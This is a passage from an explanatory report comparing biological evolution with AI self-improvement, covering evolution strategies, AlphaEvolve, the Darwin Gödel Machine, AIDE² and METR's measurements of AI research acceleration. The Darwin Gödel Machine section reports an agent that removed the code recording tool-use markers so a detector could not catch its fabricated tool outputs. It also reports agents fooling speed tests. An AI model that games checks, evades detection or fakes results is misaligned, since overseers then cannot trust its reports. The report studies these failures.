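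Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, compared all three mechanisms in a simulation where learning carried a penalty. Their agents carried strings of 0s and 1s, did better the more closely the string matched the environment, and had to gather resources before they could reproduce. Lamarckian agents adapted fastest when the penalty was small, and Darwinian agents adapted fastest when it was large. Lamarckian agents also did best when the environment changed quickly, but Darwinian agents did best when it changed slowly, because the penalty then held back the agents that learned. Baldwinian agents were usually in between. The ranking in Lo and Zhao's model therefore held in this simulation only when the penalty was small or the environment changed quickly.

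Machines can adapt in either way. Copying trained weights is Lamarckian. If a developer instead picks the network design that learns best and trains the next version from fresh weights, the process is closer to the Baldwin effect, because the new network must relearn everything but starts with a better capacity to learn.

### Gradient steps and random mutations

In Lo and Zhao's model, behaviour is a single number, which can only go up or down. A system with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, can change in far more ways. How much this matters depends on whether the system can calculate which way to change them.

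In a simple case, a system has *d* parameters, each with a best value, and its error is the sum of the squared distances from those values. Following the gradient downhill then leads straight to the optimum. If each step covers 10% of the remaining distance, the error falls to 1% of its initial value in 22 steps, whether *d* is ten or ten billion. The calculation is the same for Lamarckian learning with λ = 0.10.

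A system that cannot calculate a gradient can instead change all its parameters at random, keep the change if the error falls, and otherwise try again. When the number of parameters, *d*, is large, only about 1/√*d* of such a mutation's length lies along the line to the optimum, or 1% for ten thousand parameters, and half the time that part points the wrong way. The rest is perpendicular to that line and always increases the error. A mutation therefore has to be tiny to have a reasonable chance of helping, and then it helps only a little. Even with the ideal mutation size at every stage, the average trial removes only about 0.4/*d* of the remaining error.

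| Parameters (*d*) | Gradient steps to cut the error to 1% | Random mutations to do the same |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | about 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 22 | about 110,000 |
| 1 million | 22 | about 11 million |
| 7 billion | 22 | about 80 billion |

A gradient step takes more computation than a trial, but for a neural network usually only a few times more, so gradient learning is far faster for large networks on this simple function. Many real error functions curve steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, which slows gradient methods down. Sometimes there is no gradient to calculate. For example, if a model writes a long answer and is told only whether it was right, that feedback doesn't directly show how each weight should change.

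### Evolution strategies on billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) at Cognizant AI Lab and MIT reported that they had successfully evolved large language models by randomly changing their weights, which by this reasoning ought to be hopeless. They started from models with up to eight billion weights that had already been through ordinary training. In each round they made 30 copies of a model, added a little random noise to every weight of every copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then shifted the original model by an average of the 30 random changes, counting those that scored above average positively and those that scored below average negatively. Earlier versions of such methods, called evolution strategies, had used 10,000 or more copies on networks with at most a few million weights.

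Qiu and colleagues tested their evolution strategy on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which make a model more likely to repeat answers that scored well. Each method used the same number of scored answers. One model with seven billion weights started at 31.2% accuracy and reached 66.8% with the evolution strategy, compared with 55.1% with the better of the two reinforcement learning methods. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, went from 0.1% to 14.4% with the evolution strategy, while reinforcement learning never got it above 0.5%. Reinforcement learning also has to estimate its gradient from a sample of scored answers, and the estimate can be very noisy, so these results don't compare the evolution strategy with an exact gradient.

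*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Cognizant laboratory, found that for long stretches of training, all 30 copies performed worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. The process is like a climber in fog near the top of a hill who sends scouts a long way in random directions. All of them end up lower than the climber, but those whose routes leaned towards the summit lose less height than the rest. The climber uses their relative heights to estimate which way to go and takes a small step that way.

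Averaging matters because it cancels much of the noise. For each unit of expected movement in the useful direction, the model moves about √((*d* − 1)/*N*) units sideways, where *d* is the number of weights and *N* is the number of copies. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, that is about 15,000 units. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 random changes in each round, scaled down to the usual step size, the model still improved but did less well. Although the method has "evolution" in its name, it works less like survival of the fittest than like a crude estimate of the gradient, because no copy survives and the next version combines information from all of them.

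Moving 15,000 units sideways for each unit of progress would ruin a search on the simple function in the table. It does little harm in large trained models because most sideways directions barely affect the task. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of parameters can adapt a trained model to a new task about as well as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a case in which adjusting 13 parameters was enough for mathematical reasoning. The difficulty of blind search depends on the number of directions that affect the task, which can be far smaller than the number of weights.

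Recent papers disagree over how far this goes. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved already fairly capable models with only two copies per round, though they do not claim that two are always enough. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct evolution strategies can hardly find useful directions, and proposes searching only among directions that gradient methods have already found. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining, or learning from scratch, needs large populations. That suggests small populations work because earlier training, normally done with gradients, has left little to adjust. These results make blind search look much more practical for adapting a finished model, but they give little reason to expect that it could produce one efficiently.

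The sideways movement may also damage abilities that the task score does not measure. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies roughly matched GRPO on the new task, but the model progressively lost an earlier skill. Its weights drifted about 1,000 times further than under GRPO. However, the study tracked only that one earlier skill, and Qiu and colleagues, who trained a model to give shorter answers, found that its behaviour changed less under evolution strategies than under GRPO.

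### Faster adaptation to the wrong target

Lo and Zhao's last theorem concerns a faulty evaluator. The environment still rewards a behaviour of 0.60, but the evaluator that guides all learning and search now scores a different value highest. By the evaluator's measure, the system improves exactly as fast as before, and extra variants still speed it up. Its true regret never reaches zero, however, because the system settles on the wrong value, and more search only makes it settle there sooner.

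The harm from a wrong target depends on where that target lies. If the evaluator aims at 0.55, a system that starts at 0.40 loses about 94% of its regret before it stops improving. If the evaluator aims at 0.30, the system's true regret more than doubles while its measured results keep improving. AI developers have met the same problem in practice. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use.

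Natural selection can eventually correct the error in the model, because it depends on actual reproduction and not on the evaluator's score. The adapted lineage keeps its behaviour of 0.60 and slowly outgrows the misdirected one. A smaller error gives the adapted lineage a smaller advantage, so the correction takes longer. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the adapted lineage would need about 50 generations to reach half the population if the evaluator's target were 0.30, and about 1,800 if it were 0.55. The misdirected lineage would get close to either target in fewer than ten generations. The correction also requires some individuals that already have the right behaviour and do not follow the evaluator, so it cannot happen if every system learns from the same faulty score.

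## What have evolutionary systems driven by language models achieved?

In some recent systems, a language model writes the variants for an evolutionary search and a program tests them. These systems have improved on long-standing results in mathematics, saved Google computing time and made AI agents better at programming. They have mostly done so on problems where a program can score every attempt, and people have chosen what the score measures.

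### From random mutations to written changes

Most of these systems repeat the same loop. They keep an archive of programs with their scores and choose parents from it, usually favouring high scorers. A language model reads a parent's code and writes a changed version. The system then tests the new program automatically and adds it to the archive if it scores well enough.

Older digital evolution systems changed programs at random. The ecologist Tom Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, began with a program of 80 instructions that copied itself within a computer's memory, and the system occasionally flipped bits at random. Random changes usually break ordinary software, as Farmer and Belin observed of computer viruses, so Ray designed an instruction set in which many altered programs still ran. Parasites soon evolved that were only 45 instructions long and reproduced by running their neighbours'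 copying code.

Tierra rewarded only reproduction. In Avida, developed a few years later, programs also received extra computing time for performing logical operations. Lenski and colleagues reported in 2003 that the most complex of these operations evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. As in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, selection needed partial successes to build on.

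A language model can make changes that random mutation would almost never produce, such as adding a twenty-line function and the code that calls it. Its training on human code also makes its changes more likely to run and do something useful.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's version of this loop. The announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a fast Gemini model that supplies a wide range of ideas and a more powerful one that supplies fewer but better ones. The user describes the problem and provides a simple starting program and a test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the test to a fitness function because it determines which programs have descendants. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve can keep the archive varied by dividing it into separate "islands" or by keeping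 the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was in multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It did so by evolving a procedure that searches for such methods, through 15 mutations.

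AlphaEvolve also set a record for the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping, by finding an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. According to Znews' *Google gây sốc*, it later raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each, improving on records that had stood for 6 to 20 years. A Ramsey number is the smallest number of guests at which a party must include, for example, either 3 who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers to one another. The lower bound for this example rose from 60 to 61.

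The engineering gains in the table are Google DeepMind's own figures, taken from the 2025 announcement and from *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's review of the system's first year.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain |
|---|---|
| Assignment of jobs to machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
| A matrix multiplication routine used in Gemini | 23% faster |
| Low-level code for FlashAttention, a common component of language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
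| The way Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data | 20% less data written per request |
| A model that corrects DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | 10 times lower error |

Some of these gains feed back into AI development. The faster multiplication routine shortened the training of Gemini, which writes AlphaEvolve's programs. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in chip design. But making the multiplication routine 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, which suggests that even eliminating the routine would have saved only about 5%. The feedback is also slow, because each gain takes effect only with the next Gemini model or the next chip.

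A generation within AlphaEvolve is much shorter. It lasts as long as it takes to write and test one program, so its length depends on the problem. One search for better rules for managing a cache, a small and fast memory, took two days, while earlier work of this kind had taken people months. However, each search produces a program for one problem, and the next search starts again from a program that a person supplies.

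Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Other groups have built open-source versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach does not seem to depend on anything that only Google has.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

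Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs for other purposes, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves the agent that writes the changes. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

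The first agent consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small amount of code that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chose an agent from the archive. Another language model read the record of a task that this agent had failed and suggested one general improvement, which the agent then made to its own code. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. On the main benchmark, the most promising agents attempted another 140. Only about half of the new agents could still edit code, and all of these joined the archive, even those that scored worse than their parents.

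The system was more likely to choose agents as parents if they had high scores or few working offspring. It was about as likely to choose an agent that solved 50% of its tasks and had nine working offspring as one that solved 20% and had none. This kept weaker lineages going, and the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and they made several attempts at a task and picked the best. The best agent's SWE-bench score roughly matched the 51.0% that an existing human-designed agent scored on the same tasks with the same language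 model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from the 50 tasks used to guide the search. The best agent scored higher on these tasks than on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
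| Each change builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; each change builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, since the system made almost no progress without it. Self-modification helped too, but the system still achieved about 60% of the gain when the starting agent made every change. The comparison is unequal, though, because the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each.

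The full run took about two weeks. Two rounds ran at a time, so each new agent took around eight hours to write and test, more than twice as long as a generation of bacteria in Lenski's flasks. The machine lineage improved quickly because a single generation could add a complete new tool, not because its generations were short. The agents branched from many different parents, so the run did not produce 80 successive generations.

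The gains carried over unevenly to new tasks and language models. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, but the best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of only 4.5 points. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But on Polyglot, the evolved agent's advantage shrank to little more than one point with either Claude model.

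In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agents from making up tool use. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote what looked like the output of a successful test it had never run. To detect this, the researchers' code inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it.

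One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the problem of made-up tool use. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the code that recorded the markers the detector relied on. It still made up tool use, but the detector could no longer find any. The agent had been instructed not to change the markers, and the researchers had hidden the detection code from it. This kind of cheating was more common when they did not hide that code.

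### AIDE²

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to an AI research agent developed by their employer, Weco AI. In their system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then has a fixed budget to improve programs for machine learning, optimisation puzzles and the design of other agents. The system accepts a rewrite only if the inner agent's solutions score higher on data the inner agent has never seen.

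In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, about one every two hours. The system accepted seven, so the surviving lineage had seven generations. Its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the company's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. More than nine in ten proposals in the main run brought no measured improvement, whereas every variant in Lo and Zhao's model makes some progress.

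The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, while the first version always refined its best solution so far. The final agent also keeps a short summary of its past attempts. The first version repeated its whole history in every prompt, and by the end of a run its prompts were about 50 times longer on two of the benchmarks.

The gains carried over to four benchmarks that weren't used for selection. One of them, improving a weather forecasting model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. The final agent improved forecasting skill by 0.793 on it, compared with 0.262 for the first agent and 0.404 for the production agent. But the gains didn't grow steadily with each generation, and an earlier agent in the lineage did slightly better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

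A better agent can partly make up for a weaker language model. On a set of programming contest problems, the final agent scored 1,858 with the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash, while the first agent scored 1,796 with the much stronger Claude Fable 5 and the same budget. However, 48 of the first agent's runs at that budget, across the models, ended early because its prompts had become too long.

Despite the paper's title, the main run was not fully recursive, because the production agent wrote all 99 rewrites and the improved agents wrote none. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran another test in which one of the improved agents did the rewriting. After 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780 with the improved agent doing the rewriting and 0.782 with the production agent. They ran each version only three times and call the result inconclusive. The experiment shows that an agent can improve another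 agent's code, but not that the improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

### Merging trained models

Evolution can also change a model's weights directly. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes a method that combines several trained models with the same architecture. A recipe specifies how much each model contributes to each layer of the new one. An evolutionary algorithm proposes a batch of recipes, builds the merged models and scores them on chosen tasks, such as school mathematics problems. It then shifts the next batch towards the recipes that scored well. Here the language models evolve but do not write the changes.

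Mixing weights requires no training, so a generation takes little longer than testing one batch of models. Testing still takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to run each merged model on many questions, and *Model Merging* (2026) identifies these repeated tests as the method's main computational burden. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation finds competitive recipes with far fewer tests.

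Merging resembles sexual recombination, since one model can combine what two lineages learned separately. The result is a complete model that people can use for other tasks or merge again. But merging, like evolution strategies, could remove an ability that the test does not measure.

### The need for a good test

A search may have to score hundreds or thousands of attempts, so the test must take little computing time. It must also be reliable, because selection favours any program that scores well, whatever the reason. The test for kissing numbers is almost ideal. To check an arrangement of 593 spheres, a program only has to confirm that they all touch the central sphere and that none of the 175,528 possible pairs overlap.

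Tests of agents are more expensive and easier to fool. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot, where it used a cheaper model. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, then used these programs in training real models to measure how often the agents had fooled the speed test. In 55% of cases, the first agent's program had looked faster in the test but then crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up. For the final agent the figure was 32%, although the researchers had not selected agents for fooling the test less often.

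Selecting rewrites on hidden data may have helped. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current agent on the scores visible to the inner agent, and the system would have accepted them if it had relied on those scores. In Lo and Zhao's model, too, searching harder with a faulty evaluator only makes a system reach the wrong target sooner.

When a problem has no automatic test, people can create one or let a language model judge the attempts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would lead to valid solutions. One rejected AIDE² rewrite had a model compare solutions in pairs, and its grade was 0.090 below the current agent's, the largest drop among the rejected rewrites the paper lists. This is only one trial, but it suggests that a model's opinion is a poor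 substitute for a measurement.

The need for a test also limits what these systems can do in science. No program can reliably predict whether a new drug will work in patients, though Google DeepMind hopes that AlphaEvolve will transform drug discovery. At Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, AlphaEvolve made molecular simulations about four times faster, and speed is easy to measure. Mathematical proof offers a more reliable test where it applies. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of agents with proof-checking software to improve algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

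### What people still decide

All four systems are breeder scenarios, and people fix much of the machinery as well as the test.

| System | What evolves | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a given problem | The problem, starting program, test and language models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code and prompts | The language models, benchmarks and rules for choosing parents |
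| AIDE² | The inner agent's code | The language models, outer agent, tasks, budget and rule for accepting rewrites |
| Model merging | The proportions in which models are mixed | The original models, tasks and search algorithm |

Newer systems change some of these parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges each agent by its own success and that of all its descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents goes further and lets agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

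In both the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², the language model itself stayed the same throughout the main run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually produce a better model by rewriting its own training program. They did not try this, because training a model takes a lot of computation.

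## How much faster is AI improving than organisms evolve, and what holds it back?

AI companies already use their language models to help develop the next ones, although people still direct the work. At Anthropic, a leading AI company, the pace of improvement seems to have roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. How this pace compares with that of biological evolution depends heavily on what you measure.

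### How long a task an AI can complete

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses the risks of AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed judging an AI by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the AI succeeds at half the time.

To find the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

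According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so it doesn't work for two hours. It also can't do everything an experienced employee does in two hours. The tasks require no knowledge of an existing project, and a program can mark the answers, so the human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer.

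METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) revised its tasks and re-estimated 14 models, which gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The doubling time for recent progress is often quoted as four months.

The best models have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but performance on tasks that called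 for judgement lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more skilled professionals did the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

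A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons came while AI systems were moving through this easier range.

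The rate also depends on whether a model can reason in writing before it answers. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests on 43 benchmarks without such reasoning. In these tests, models like GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019.

### Capability indexes and the interval between models

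The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI together, so systems that took different tests can be compared. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models that METR measured. A doubling every four months would therefore be about 15 points a year.

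Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated on three measures, with the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare. Progress in programming is therefore a poor guide to progress in work that is harder to check.

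Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval between models has become short. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, or roughly one every six weeks. Outsiders who can only test public models may therefore underestimate how capable AI is and how fast it has recently improved.

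### The rate in darwins

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year. Each doubling raises its natural logarithm by ln 2, or 0.693, so the logarithm rises by 2.08 a year, a rate of about 2.1 million darwins.

| What changes | Rate in darwins |
|---|---|
| Mean of the 503 biological rates in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* | 3,187 |
| Fastest of those 503 | about 298,000 |
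| Time horizon without written reasoning, doubling every year | about 690,000 |
| Time horizon, doubling every seven months | about 1.2 million |
| Time horizon, doubling every four months | about 2.1 million |
| Time horizon, doubling every 89 days | about 2.8 million |
| Drug resistance of bacteria over ten days on an antibiotic plate | more than 300 million |

At a doubling every four months, AI would be improving about 650 times faster than the average biological rate and seven times faster than the highest of the 503 rates. The bacteria on the antibiotic plate would still be evolving about 160 times faster than AI was improving.

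These ratios don't mean much, because the choice of scale is arbitrary. If an animal grows without changing shape, its weight evolves at three times as many darwins as its length. There are even more ways to measure AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of AI use inside the company, gives the success rate of its agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which is 1.2 million darwins. The same change, measured as a fall in the failure rate from 77% to 54%, is only 0.6 million darwins.

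A tooth's length is also a property of the animal, whereas a time horizon depends on the tasks METR chose and the people it hired. Rates measured over short intervals are high in biology too, and the AI figures cover a few years at most. Nobody expects the AI rates to last. A one-hour horizon that doubled every four months would exceed the age of the universe in less than sixteen years.

With a new model every six weeks and task length doubling every four months, each model can handle tasks about 27% longer than the last one could. Lenski's bacteria needed 50,000 generations to grow about 70% faster than their ancestor. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that AI progresses quickly because each generation changes a great deal, even though its generations are hundreds of times longer than those of bacteria.

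### Where the improvement comes from

AI companies train models with more computing power and find ways to get more out of it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods. A method that achieves the same result with half the computation counts as a multiplier of two. If a company triples its computation and doubles its efficiency, its effective compute rises sixfold.

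Better training data can have the same effect as a better method. People devise most of these improvements, with growing help from AI. Each source's contribution is hard to determine. METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, training computation and the staff responsible for particular advances, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

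Very little of AI's improvement comes from natural selection. A model acquires most of its abilities from gradient training, which involves no reproduction. Developing new methods is more like evolution, because researchers try many ideas and build the next model with the few that work. But they usually have a reason for trying an idea, and they decide which ones to keep, so the process is closer to selective breeding. Market competition is closer to natural selection, since companies retire models that lose their users.

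### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". A company crosses it when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic did not believe it had crossed the threshold and invited METR to check.

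METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which means 80% of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace went from one unit to two, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of a unit, or 40% of the total.

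METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic wrote in its stock market flotation papers that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks it already has.

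The twofold figure is uncertain for several reasons. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. The estimate also depends on the unreleased models, since an earlier estimate that excluded the newest of them was 1.7. Because of the redactions, the public also has to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

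Outside researchers also disagree about the cause. Naam points out that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in every kind of spending, so its findings don't directly contradict this. METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. METR's full reasoning is not public, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

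Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

### What researchers gain from AI

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledged that this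 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Still, Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress would require a very large gain for researchers. Suppose that computation and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress. To double the total from two units to four while computation still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast.

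Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computation, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, the range is four to nine times. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which makes good ones harder to find. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that AI now multiplies research labour by about ten.

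OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents much less than that. The company asked them, in separate questions, how much of their team's staff or computing power they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of staff and 30% of computing power. If a team with the agents and 60% of its staff would do as well as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. By Cotra's formula, the answer about computing power gives a factor of only about 1.4. These answers are hypothetical, come from a different company and are no more reliable than Anthropic's polls, but they show how much estimates of the gain can differ when the question changes.

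OpenAI's records of completed work are firmer evidence. Its agents' success rate rose to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% in March to 35% in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The table combines some of OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Some rows cover a single task and others a broad category.

| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
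|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Naam used data of this kind to estimate agents' time horizon in real research, meaning the length of task they can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

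Part of the gap arises because METR bases its human times on professionals it hires. A specialist who already knows the project may work up to ten times faster than they do, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The rest may come from the messiness of real work. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But researchers tend to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which could hide some of the progress.

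### What slows AI research down

Experiments take time and computing power even when an AI writes the code in seconds. If half of a project is spent waiting for experiments to finish, doing everything else ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. Researchers could run more experiments at once, but they would need more chips, along with the data centres and electricity to run them.

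Running agents also uses this computing power, leaving less for other work. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time per day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. The top tenth used at least $23,000 worth per day.

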